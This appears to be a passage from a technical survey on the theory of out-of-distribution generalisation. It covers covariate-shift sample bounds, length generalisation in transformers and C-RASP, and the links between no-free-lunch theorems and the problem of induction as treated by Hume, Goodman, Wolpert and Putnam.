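A finite sample may still be far too large to collect. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study covariate shift under very favourable conditions and find that the required number of examples grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound. Suppose that no input is more than twice as frequent in the test as in training, and that the learner knows a very small class containing a perfect rule for the test environment. The class has a VC dimension of 1, which means that its rules can produce every combination of labels on some single input but not on any two. For some such classes, a learner that is to have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability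 at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$, needs at least

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|\mathcal{X}|}$$

examples, counting labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs together. Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs. Black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels already give $2^{256}$ possible inputs, so with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the learner would need about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ examples. The difficulty is that the known class need not contain a good rule for the training environment. If it contains a perfect one, Ben-David notes, a constant multiple of the usual amount of training data is enough and the learner needs no test inputs at all.

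These constructions allow the correct label to change abruptly from one input to its neighbour, which real labels seldom do. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a slight change in the light. Ben-David describes a guarantee that uses this regularity, for a learner that gives each test input the label of the nearest training input. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, a limit on how much more frequent any region can be in the test data than in the training data, and that inputs with different labels are rarely close together. Under these assumptions, more training data lowers the bound on the learner's error, but slowly. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, the part of the bound that depends on the sample size $m$ shrinks as $m^{-1/(d+1)}$. With nine coordinates, halving that part takes 1,024 times as much data, and a photograph has far more than nine coordinates.

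One could also reply that the impossibility theorems consider only the worst labelling, which may be rare. Dong and colleagues therefore give each possible world a probability and study the learner with the lowest average error. In one of their examples, the inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels, with every direction equally likely. The learner has unlimited labelled data from one quarter of the circle. Half of the time the line crosses that quarter, and the learner can work out every label on the circle. Otherwise all the training labels are the same, and the line must cross the two neighbouring quarters at an unknown angle. The learner's best guess is then that the line runs through the middle of those quarters, which gives an average error of 25% on test inputs from either one. Averaged over all directions, the error is 12.5%.

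This is much better than 1/2, but the learner also knows much more. It knows that a line through the centre separates the labels and how likely each direction is. The example also shows that the distance between training and test inputs does not reliably predict difficulty. If the test inputs come from the opposite quarter, which is farther away, the learner makes no errors, because opposite points on the circle always have opposite labels.

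Unlabelled test inputs can also settle the labels, provided that they differ between possible worlds. In another example by Dong and colleagues, the test inputs lie on a line segment of unknown position, and the boundary between the labels always passes through the segment's midpoint and a known point among the training inputs. A learner can find the midpoint from the unlabelled inputs, and can then tell which side has which label from almost any single labelled training example. The best learner makes no errors, although no test input occurs in training. Unlabelled data cannot settle the labels in Ben-David and colleagues' constructions because the test inputs are the same in both worlds.

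### Colour and shape

The same problem arises in examples less contrived than labels that alternate along a line. The coloured digits of Ye and colleagues are red 0s and blue 1s in training, and blue 0s and red 1s in the test. One developer might want the digit named and another the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), both ordinary tasks. The two developers would supply exactly the same labelled training images, but their tasks give opposite labels for every test image, so any predictor's test risks for the two sum to 1. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction also involves two rules that fit every observation so far but disagree about later ones.

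Collecting data from more training environments does not help if they all have this pattern, because a hundred identical environments are equivalent to one large one. A method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label would find that colour is perfectly stable. Ye and colleagues make this precise by defining a feature's variation as the largest difference between its distributions in any two environments, among inputs with the same label. They call a problem learnable if, for every feature informative about the label, some increasing function $s$ of its variation in the training environments bounds its variation in all environments. They also require $s(0) = 0$, so an informative feature that does not vary in training cannot vary elsewhere. Colour has a variation of 0 over the training environments but the largest possible variation once the swapped environment is included,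 so no such function exists and the problem is unlearnable in their sense.

More training data does not help when colour and shape agree in *all* of it. If they disagreed in one image out of a thousand, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 red 1s and blue 0s, and a larger sample would contain more. The labels of those images would show which task the developer intended. When the agreement is perfect, a sample of any size contains no such images. Restricting the hypothesis class to the shape rule and the colour rule does not help either, since both fit all the training data.

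## Why a small hypothesis class is not enough

Yang and colleagues prove that assuming the correct rule comes from a small, known class is not enough to avoid the impossibility results. A small class helps in ordinary statistical learning because the margin of error grows only slowly with the number of candidate rules. But no number of red 0s and blue 1s can distinguish even two rules, the colour task and the shape task. More generally, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and at least three candidate rules, then for any size there is a training set of that size on which two of the rules agree completely.

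### Revealing the inputs in stages

Their set-up removes every difficulty except the gap between training and test. The possible inputs form an infinite list, such as the whole numbers or all finite strings of letters. A *hierarchy* is a sequence of growing finite regions that together contain every input. At stage $n$ the learner receives the correct label, 0 or 1, of every input in the $n$th region, so there is no label noise or sampling error. The correct rule belongs to a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ that the learner knows. The learner has identified the rule by stage $N$ if, from then on, its predictor is right on every input, seen or unseen.

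If any mix of inputs may occur, an environment could consist entirely of one input that the predictor gets wrong. A single error therefore brings the worst-case risk to 1, which is why the predictor must be perfect.

A hierarchy is in effect an order in which inputs come to light, and stopping at any stage splits the inputs into a training part and a test part. How many stages the learner needs may depend on the order, on which rule is correct, or on both. Yang and colleagues work out when each kind of guarantee is possible:

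| What the number of stages may depend on | When some learner achieves it |
|---|---|
| The correct rule and the order | The class is countable |
| The order only | The class is finite |
| The correct rule only | The set of inputs is finite |
| Neither | The set of inputs is finite |

The two conditions on the set of inputs apply to classes of more than two rules.

A class is countable if one can list its rules as number 1, number 2 and so on, even if the list never ends. The learner can then return the first rule on the list that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the correct one, and each disagrees with it on some input that the learner eventually sees. The learner therefore settles on the correct rule after finitely many labels. Conversely, a successful learner must return each rule in response to at least one finite set of labelled inputs. There are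 only countably many such sets, so the class must be countable.

This guarantee is weak, because a learner can have the right rule without any evidence that it is right. Suppose the class contains "always 0" and, for each whole number $i$, the rule that answers 1 on $i$ and 0 everywhere else. If "always 0" is correct and comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start. But after it has seen every number up to a million, the rule that answers 1 only on 1,000,001 still fits equally well, and some rule of this kind will still fit however many more numbers it sees.

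With a finite class, the learner can know when it has finished. Any two rules differ on some input, and once the learner has gone far enough through the order to see such an input for every pair, only the correct rule still fits. With an infinite class, no single stage is late enough for every rule, because $k$ inputs can be labelled in at most $2^k$ ways and so can separate at most $2^k$ rules.

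### Three rules on the whole numbers

Now suppose that the same number of stages must be enough for every order. Take any three rules $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. There are only two labels, so at least two of the three rules agree on each input. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. For any number $M$, choose an order that begins with $M$ of these inputs. At stage $M$ the learner has the same data whichever rule of the pair is correct, so it returns the same predictor and is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Therefore no number of stages is enough for every order.

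For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 upwards and the three rules "always 0", "always 1" and "1 if odd". A developer trains on even numbers only:

| Rule | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | … | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if odd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the training labels are all 0, the first one rules out "always 1". The other two rules fit a million even numbers as well as they fit one, but they give opposite labels to every odd number. If the inputs had come in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, two would have been enough to identify the rule. The learner can eventually be sure of the rule in every order, but putting more even numbers first can delay this for arbitrarily long.

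A class of two rules can escape. "Always 0" and "always 1" differ everywhere, so a single label identifies the correct one in any order. In general, two rules that agree on only $k$ inputs need at most $k+1$ labels. Adding "1 if odd" to this pair is enough to destroy the guarantee. (With more than two labels, the argument needs one more rule than there are labels.)

Real inputs have a maximum size, so there are finitely many of them, and a learner that has seen them all has nothing left to predict. This makes the guarantee technically true but useless in practice, because two of any three rules agree on at least a third of the inputs. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, that is more than $3.8 \times 10^{76}$ images, and an unlucky order could present all of them before any image that distinguishes the two rules.

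### A no-free-lunch theorem about orders

Yang and colleagues state the result as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, and any number $M$, the inputs can be revealed one at a time in an order that makes every learner fail to identify some rule in the class by stage $M$. The classical no-free-lunch theorem concerns learners that must cope with every possible labelling. Here, three possible labellings are enough to make every learner fail on at least one of them, and the order depends only on the class, not on the learner.

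A preference for simple rules does not help either. Suppose the class is infinite but has only finitely many rules up to any complexity $s$, as with programs ranked by length. In a fixed order, some stage $N(s)$ separates all the rules up to that complexity. Yang and colleagues show that for any function $B$ that grows without limit, however fast, there is an order in which $N(s)$ exceeds $B(s)$ for all large enough $s$. They conclude that a guarantee depends on both the hypothesis class and the train-test split.

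Data from a single source tends to leave out some inputs systematically, even if nobody trains a program on even numbers only. In one case, a client supplied no photographs of yaks. Such an omission matters whenever two plausible rules differ only on the missing inputs.

Such rules need not look contrived. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compare the function $\sin x$ with a polynomial of degree 9 that approximates it. The two differ by at most about 1% between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but diverge rapidly outside that interval. A neural network trained on values of $\sin x$ in this interval had an error of 0.3% there and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When the same network was given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, its error was 0.3% in both regions, because these inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats. If the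 polynomial had been the correct rule, the network with these inputs would have had an error of 99.8% outside the training interval.

These two functions are not exactly equal on the training interval, so enough data can distinguish them. For $n$ noisy observations, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can pick the right function in both cases with a probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical difference between the functions, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is 100 times the difference, the limit is 52% for 100 observations and almost 100% for a million. If two functions agree exactly on the training interval, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the limit is 50% for any number of observations.

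Restricting the order in which examples arrive can restore a guarantee, even for an infinite class. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that sees only positive examples, meaning inputs with the label 1. Let the inputs be points with whole-number coordinates, and let each rule assign the label 1 only to the points on one line $y = at + b$, with $a$ and $b$ whole numbers. Two different lines share at most one point, so any two distinct positive examples identify the correct line. If negative examples could come first, the first million examples could be points that lie on neither of two lines, and the learner could not tell those lines apart.

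### Allowing some error

The difficulty may come from requiring a perfect predictor. Suppose we instead require only a small risk under a fixed test distribution $Q$ that gives every input positive probability. For any one order, this is easy to achieve. A learner that returns a rule consistent with the data can be wrong only on inputs it has not seen, and the total probability of those inputs under $Q$ shrinks towards 0 as the regions grow.

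There is still no number of stages that works for every order. Suppose two rules agree on infinitely many inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the probability under $Q$ of the inputs where they differ. If the order begins with inputs where they agree, the training data cannot distinguish them, so by the earlier inequality the learner's risk is at least $\Delta/2$ when one of the two rules is correct. For example, if $Q$ gives the number $k$ a probability of $2^{-k}$, the odd numbers have a total probability of 2/3. After any number of even inputs, every learner then has a risk of at least 1/3 for at least one of the rules "always 0" and "1 if odd".

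Random training data avoids this problem if the training distribution $P$ can produce every input, as the earlier result on full coverage showed for finite classes. The proof also gives a sample size. For each pair of rules, consider the probability under $P$ of drawing an input on which they differ, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest of these probabilities. With $m$ rules, the chance that $n$ draws fail to separate some pair is at most

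$$m(m-1)(1-\alpha)^n.$$

If odd numbers make up 1% of the training draws, then $\alpha = 0.01$ for the three rules above, and 477 draws bring this chance below 5%. If they make up one draw in a billion, the formula gives about 4.8 billion draws. If they never occur, $\alpha$ is 0 and more draws never lower the bound, even if the training distribution has infinitely many even numbers in its support.

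### Few mistakes, at an unknown time

A learner that keeps receiving correct labels can have a guarantee that holds for every order of the regions, provided the guarantee counts mistakes rather than stages. At each stage, the learner predicts the labels in a new region and then sees the correct ones. A stage with any wrong prediction counts as one mistake.

For a finite class, the learner can take a majority vote among the rules that still fit. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. With three rules, the learner therefore makes at most one mistake, and with a thousand at most nine, whatever order the examples come in. For classes in general, the best possible bound is the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest $d$ for which an opponent can ask $d$ questions in a row, choosing each after seeing the earlier labels, such that either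 label always fits some rule in the class that also fits the earlier labels.

In the whole-number example, a learner that has seen a million even numbers labelled 0 may predict 0 for the first odd number. If the correct label is 1, that is its only mistake, because "1 if odd" is then the only rule left. The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, and the first odd number can be delayed indefinitely. The bound also holds only if the learner is told when it is wrong. If the developer had released the predictor "always 0" after training and never updated it, the predictor would have been wrong on every odd number.

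Some infinite classes also have a mistake bound. If each rule answers 1 on exactly one whole number, a learner can predict 0 until that number appears, and so makes at most one mistake. But no fixed number of observations is enough to identify every rule in the class, since after $N$ numbers with the label 0 the special number could be any later one. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) requires only that the learner make finitely many mistakes, with no limit set in advance. A learner can do this exactly when the class is a countable union of classes that each have a mistake bound. If the set of inputs is countable, this condition is equivalent to the class being countable, which is also the requirement for the weakest of the four guarantees.

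### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

A guarantee becomes possible if the order is fixed in advance, and ordering by input length has been studied a great deal. *Length generalisation* occurs when a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, learns a task from short inputs and then succeeds on longer ones. In practice, transformers do this erratically. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, recall experiments from 2021 in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, regardless of model size, although training on 30 digits allowed some generalisation to 60.

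*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies how long the training inputs must be for an ideal learner that knows the correct label of every string up to length $N$, has unlimited computing power and returns the simplest rule that fits. This learner needs $N$ to be large enough that any two rules up to the complexity of the correct one differ on some string of length at most $N$. No other learner can succeed on all such rules with a smaller $N$. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) relaxes the requirement to approximate agreement on longer strings.

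Several of the bounds concern C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute. Its programs count the earlier positions in a string that meet some condition and then compare the counts, for example to check whether a string has more a's than b's. The number of layers in a program is how deeply one count can depend on another. Programs in the positive fragment of the language can compare counts with fixed thresholds but cannot subtract one count from another.

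| Class of rules | Training length that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with up to $c$ states | $2c-2$ | Chen and colleagues |
| Context-free grammars, even linear ones | No computable bound | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP, constants up to $T$ | Order of $T^2$ | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP, constants up to $T$, $K$ counting conditions | $T$ to a power of order $K$ | Chen and colleagues |
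| Full C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable bound | Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Positive C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers | Exponential in the size of the program or transformer | Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Idealised transformers with one or two layers, approximate agreement | Grows with the size of the weights and the accuracy required | Izzo and colleagues |

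Even without a computable bound, some finite length suffices for each complexity, but that length grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. Chen and colleagues show that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. One direction holds because, if we could calculate the bound, we could compare the two rules on every string up to that length, and they would be the same if they never disagreed.

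Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to settle the question for C-RASP. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, they construct a two-layer program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. The numbers of x's, y's and z's in the string are the values of the unknowns. The work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have solutions. So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string, or whether it is equivalent to one that accepts none. The bound for restricted two-layer programs still holds because those programs lack constant terms, so they cannot express conditions such as "at most four more a's than b's".

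The exponential bound for the positive fragment cannot be improved in the worst case. A program that accepts only the string of exactly $n$ a's can store $n$ in binary, which takes about 30 digits when $n$ is one billion. A learner that never sees a string of that length cannot distinguish this program from one that accepts nothing.

Listing every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of examples. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a single exponential for positive C-RASP and one-layer C-RASP. They prove that two different programs always differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, a billion times, then b", so the learner needs only strings of this kind. Their result may explain why transformers fail to tell whether a string has an even number of a's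 and at most $k$ of them when $k$ is only 50. This failure conflicts with a widely used hypothesis that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a C-RASP program can solve, since this task is one of them. The bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$ for this task, but only polynomial for checking whether there are more than $k$ a's, which transformers learn much better. An upper bound cannot prove that so many examples are necessary, but the experiments are consistent with that.

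In practice the training strings are a random sample. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat the number of strings and their length together. They first derive a length $C$ such that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to $C$ agree on all strings whatsoever. Suppose then that a learner fits $N$ random strings of length up to $K$, over an alphabet of $s$ letters. With high probability, its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

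$$\frac{2B}{N\,a(K)},$$

where $B$ depends on the size of the transformers and the confidence required, and $a(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. If $K$ is below $C$, then $a(K)$ is 0 and the bound gives no assurance at all, whatever the number of strings. With two letters and $C = 20$, strings of length 20 give $a(K) = 2^{-20}$, while strings of length 40 give about 0.56. Doubling the length therefore does as much for the bound as multiplying the number of strings by 590,000.

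*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) states that the guarantees for C-RASP assume an idealised learning model, in which transformers trained on longer and longer inputs converge to a single algorithm. Ordinary training may find a different rule that fits the same data.

### Why the bounds do not carry over to difficulty

Izzo and colleagues show why short strings are informative about long ones. For any long string, they construct a short one on which each of the two transformers they compare behaves nearly as it does on the long one, for example by keeping the proportions of the relevant letters. If the two transformers agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. The argument works only if this short string is in the training data, and training on all strings up to a given length ensures that it is.

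If strings are presented in an order not based on length, the learner may never see one that distinguishes two rules. Consider strings of a's and b's and two rules, "accept everything" and "accept if there is no b". Finite automata with at most two states can express both, so by the formula $2c-2$ all strings of length up to 2 are enough to identify either. Now suppose that a teacher regards b's as the difficult part and begins with a, aa, aaa and so on. The two rules agree on all of these, so even a million such strings would not show the learner which rule is correct. Only the order has changed, while the class of rules and the measure of complexity are the same.

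Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for transformers. A bound for training on short strings and testing on long ones does not by itself give a bound for training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones, or for training on plans with few steps and testing on plans with many. But where no algorithm can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent, the lack of a computable bound extends to every order that a computer can list.

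Length is also a poor stand-in for difficulty in real data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Longer answers went with harder questions in a set of mathematics problems (a rank correlation of 0.56), but with easier ones in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (−0.28). They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the gap between the training and test levels widened, and at some distant levels the trained model did worse than before training.

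Revealing inputs in a different order can also make learning easier than revealing them by length. For any countable class, Yang and colleagues list the rules and construct an order in which stage $m$ separates the first $m$ rules. Each stage adds a rule and reveals inputs that distinguish it from every earlier one. This works even for classes with no computable bound on length, but whoever chooses the order must already know where the rules differ.

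## The link to no-free-lunch theorems and the problem of induction

A learner needs assumptions to go beyond its data, and the data do not supply them. Philosophers discussed this as the problem of induction long before machine learning existed, and in the 1990s computer scientists gave it a mathematical form in the no-free-lunch theorems. Writers on machine learning often conflate four claims about this problem. The claims rest on different assumptions, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

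### Four claims

David Hume argued in 1748 that no non-circular argument shows that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) present his argument as a dilemma in which a justification of induction must either be a deduction or appeal to experience. Deduction fails because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun, which has risen every day so far, will not rise tomorrow. Weakening the conclusion to "it will probably rise" does not help, because we can also suppose without contradiction that inductive conclusions are usually false. An appeal to experience, such as "induction has worked so far", is itself an induction, so it assumes what it was meant to prove.

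Solving Hume's problem would not solve Nelson Goodman's riddle from 1946, because a guarantee that past patterns will continue would not settle which patterns to continue. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses a simplified version of the riddle, in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two rules give different predictions for 2030. Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on one's vocabulary. We have to mention a date to define "grue", but if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter".

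The sparsity paper prefers rules that depend on few features of the input. Suppose the features are the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The ordinary colour rule then needs one feature and the grue rule needs two, so the paper's preference favours the ordinary rule. But this result depends on the list of features. If the second feature were instead "emerald before 2030, sapphire from 2030 on", the grue rule would need one feature and the ordinary rule two. The paper accepts this and assumes that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as those of sight and hearing.

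David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem concerns an average. Suppose that there are finitely many possible inputs and two labels, and that we count a learner's errors only on inputs outside its training set. Averaged evenly over all labelling functions, every learner then has an error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each of which is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. The two remaining kinds allow four labellings:

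| Learner's answers for the two unseen kinds | Correct: not, not | Correct: not, tasty | Correct: tasty, not | Correct: tasty, tasty | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not, not (continues the pattern) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tasty, tasty (reverses the pattern) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The other two possible pairs of answers give the same four errors in a different order. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a learner has seen $m$ of $n$ inputs and there are $k$ labels, $k^{n-m}$ labelling functions fit the data. Exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input, so every answer is right for $1/k$ of these functions.

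Leaving out the inputs already seen usually changes the expected error only slightly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that, for inputs made of 40 yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely, the change is less than about one part in a million when there are fewer than a million training examples.

The remaining claim is the worst-case one, that for every deterministic predictor there is an environment in which it is always wrong. Label reversal proves it. The four claims compare as follows:

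| Claim | What it assumes about distributions | Average or maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hume: no non-circular argument supports induction | Nothing | Neither |
| Goodman: the same evidence fits rules that part later | Nothing | Neither |
| Wolpert: every learner's error on unseen inputs averages 1/2 | One fixed source of inputs and one labelling function for training and test | Average over labelling functions |
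| Worst case: every predictor has a bad environment | Nothing, since the test distribution may differ from the training distribution in any way | Maximum over environments |

Wolpert's theorem involves no change between training and test, so it limits ordinary in-distribution learning as well. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) merges the theorem with the claim about out-of-distribution generalisation, stating it as the impossibility of calling one learning outcome better than another without an assumption about the distribution of the test set. But knowing exactly how often each test input occurs would leave Wolpert's average at 1/2. Changing that average requires an assumption about which labelling functions are more likely than others.

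### Putnam's diagonal argument

The worst-case claim has a counterpart for predictors that receive the correct answer after each prediction. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define by formula how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the attack using two conditions on an ideal method. The method should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and it should itself be computable. Putnam proved that no method of Carnap's kind meets both conditions.

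The proof uses the same construction as Legg's against computer programs: each new symbol is the one to which the method gives the lower probability. The method is computable, so the sequence is too, but the method never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. (Putnam's own proof used a weaker computability condition and was more involved. Later authors simplified it.)

Carnap in effect shrank the admissible set. In one of Putnam's examples, the objects at prime-numbered positions in a row are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam objected that scientists could discover the prime-number pattern, so an adequate account of their reasoning should allow for it.

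Assuming that the world is computable excludes almost all infinite sequences, because there are only countably many programs. But for every computable predictor, the assumption still allows a sequence on which that predictor always fails. Limiting the computing time available to the world is not enough either. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a rule predicting the opposite of a given predictor takes about as long to compute as the predictor itself.

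Assuming that the sequence follows a computable rule would be a strong enough restriction if the predictor did not have to be computable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a predictor that gives every computable rule some positive initial weight, predicts with the weighted average, and after each symbol moves weight towards the rules that gave that symbol a higher probability. Its loss on each symbol is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that symbol. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of a rule with initial weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If a rule with initial weight $2^{-1000}$ predicts the sequence perfectly, the predictor therefore loses at most 1,000 bits in total. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 1,000 times.

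Putnam's argument implies that no computer can carry out this mixture. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a related method that favours sequences generated by short programs. A computer can approximate this method ever more closely, but the user has to stop the approximation at some point to get a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it too.

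### Are all learners equally unjustified?

Wolpert summed up his theorems in the 1990s by writing that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". This can be read sceptically, as meaning that no learner is more justified than any other. His standard example is cross-validation, a common procedure that tests several learners on held-out training data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors, yet both procedures have the same average error over all labelling functions on inputs outside the training set.

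Critics replied that the even average assumes that learning is impossible. Weighting all labelling functions equally is the same as drawing each input's label independently and uniformly at random, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in every labelling function will give each of the $k$ labels a probability of $1/k$ on every unseen input, however much data arrives.

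Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he never claimed the universe works this way. He treats the even average as a mathematical tool for comparing learners, and argues that saying real problems are distributed unevenly does not identify the learner that suits them. He also proves a version of the theorem that averages over all ways of weighting the labelling functions. A learner that does better than another under some weightings must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

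Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by the move to a higher level, because one can still ask why all weightings should count equally. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems at all. They keep a weaker statement that needs no average: for every learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

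Their main reply to the sceptic is that many standard learners do not take only data. They also need a model, such as a hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$, which the user must choose for each problem. One can then ask how well a learner does relative to that choice. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, a learner that picks the rule in $\mathcal{F}$ with the fewest errors on $n$ independent training examples has an expected risk of at most

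$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R^P(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

A learner that picks the rule with the *most* training errors comes within the same margin of the worst rule in the class. So the choice between these two learners is justified relative to $\mathcal{F}$, even if the choice of $\mathcal{F}$ itself is not. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. When coin tosses decide the labels and there are enough examples to make the margin small, the best and worst rules in the class should both have risks close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which one a learner picks.

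A small example by Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of model. The inputs and labels are the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. A learner sees that $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. Among functions of the form $ax + b$, only $f(x) = x$ fits, and it gives $f(0) = 0$. Among functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$, only $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fits, and it gives $f(0) = 9$. Each class has 361 members, so the bound above adds the same margin for both, even though most people would call the second class contrived.

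### When the model must describe unseen environments

The reply to the sceptic assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, which does not hold in out-of-distribution problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantees require this assumption. They say the guarantees can be extended to stationary data, whose statistical properties do not change over time, but "not much beyond".

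In that setting, Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which picking the rule with the most training errors is provably better than picking the one with the fewest, and they think it very unlikely that anyone will find one. Such a condition is easy to find once the environment can change. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of alternating points, a threshold rule with no training errors is wrong on every test point except at most one. The threshold rule with the most training errors predicts 1 everywhere, which is correct for every test point. Both rules come from the same hypothesis class.

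One can repair the reply by treating the restriction on environments as part of the model. The learner's justification is then conditional on three inputs, namely the data, a hypothesis class and a set of admissible environments. Guarantees for unseen environments generally take this form, bounding the risk if the new environment belongs to the admissible set.

The repaired reply gives the user less than the original, though. The bound above holds even if the hypothesis class contains no good rule. In that case the learner returns a poor predictor, but the user can tell from its many training errors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* mentions this kind of model checking as a second use of the theory. If the admissible set leaves out the new environment, the user gets no such warning, because the predictor may make no errors in training and be wrong throughout the test, as in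 the example of alternating points.

With neural networks, it may not even be clear what the model is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that large networks can represent almost any continuous function, so the hypothesis class excludes very little. The assumptions that make learning work seem to come from the training procedure, which tends to find particular kinds of solution. Nobody writes these assumptions down as an admissible set, so a developer cannot easily compare them with what is known about where the network will be used.

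### The regress objection

Developers usually defend a restriction by citing experience. If ten hospitals differed only in their scanners and their mix of patients, for example, a developer might assume that an eleventh will differ only in those ways. This is an induction from seen environments to an unseen one, so it faces the problem that the restriction was supposed to solve.

Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a theorem by treating each whole labelling function as a single observation. With two inputs and two labels, each environment has one of four labellings. Whatever labellings the first ten environments had, the eleventh has each of the four in exactly a quarter of the possible continuations of the series. Learning from past problems which assumptions to make is therefore also a learning problem, with its own no-free-lunch theorem.

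Selection alone does not solve this problem, even though evolution produced animals that learn well from ancestors that knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary infinite population in which each creature computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day, every creature receives the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days with different numbers, all survivors are right on those three. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will be right on a new number on the fourth day. Selection gives better results only if some functions, such as ones that simple molecular machinery can compute, were more common from the beginning.

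*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that choosing assumptions by a more elaborate or formal procedure only moves the problem, because the procedure needs assumptions of its own.

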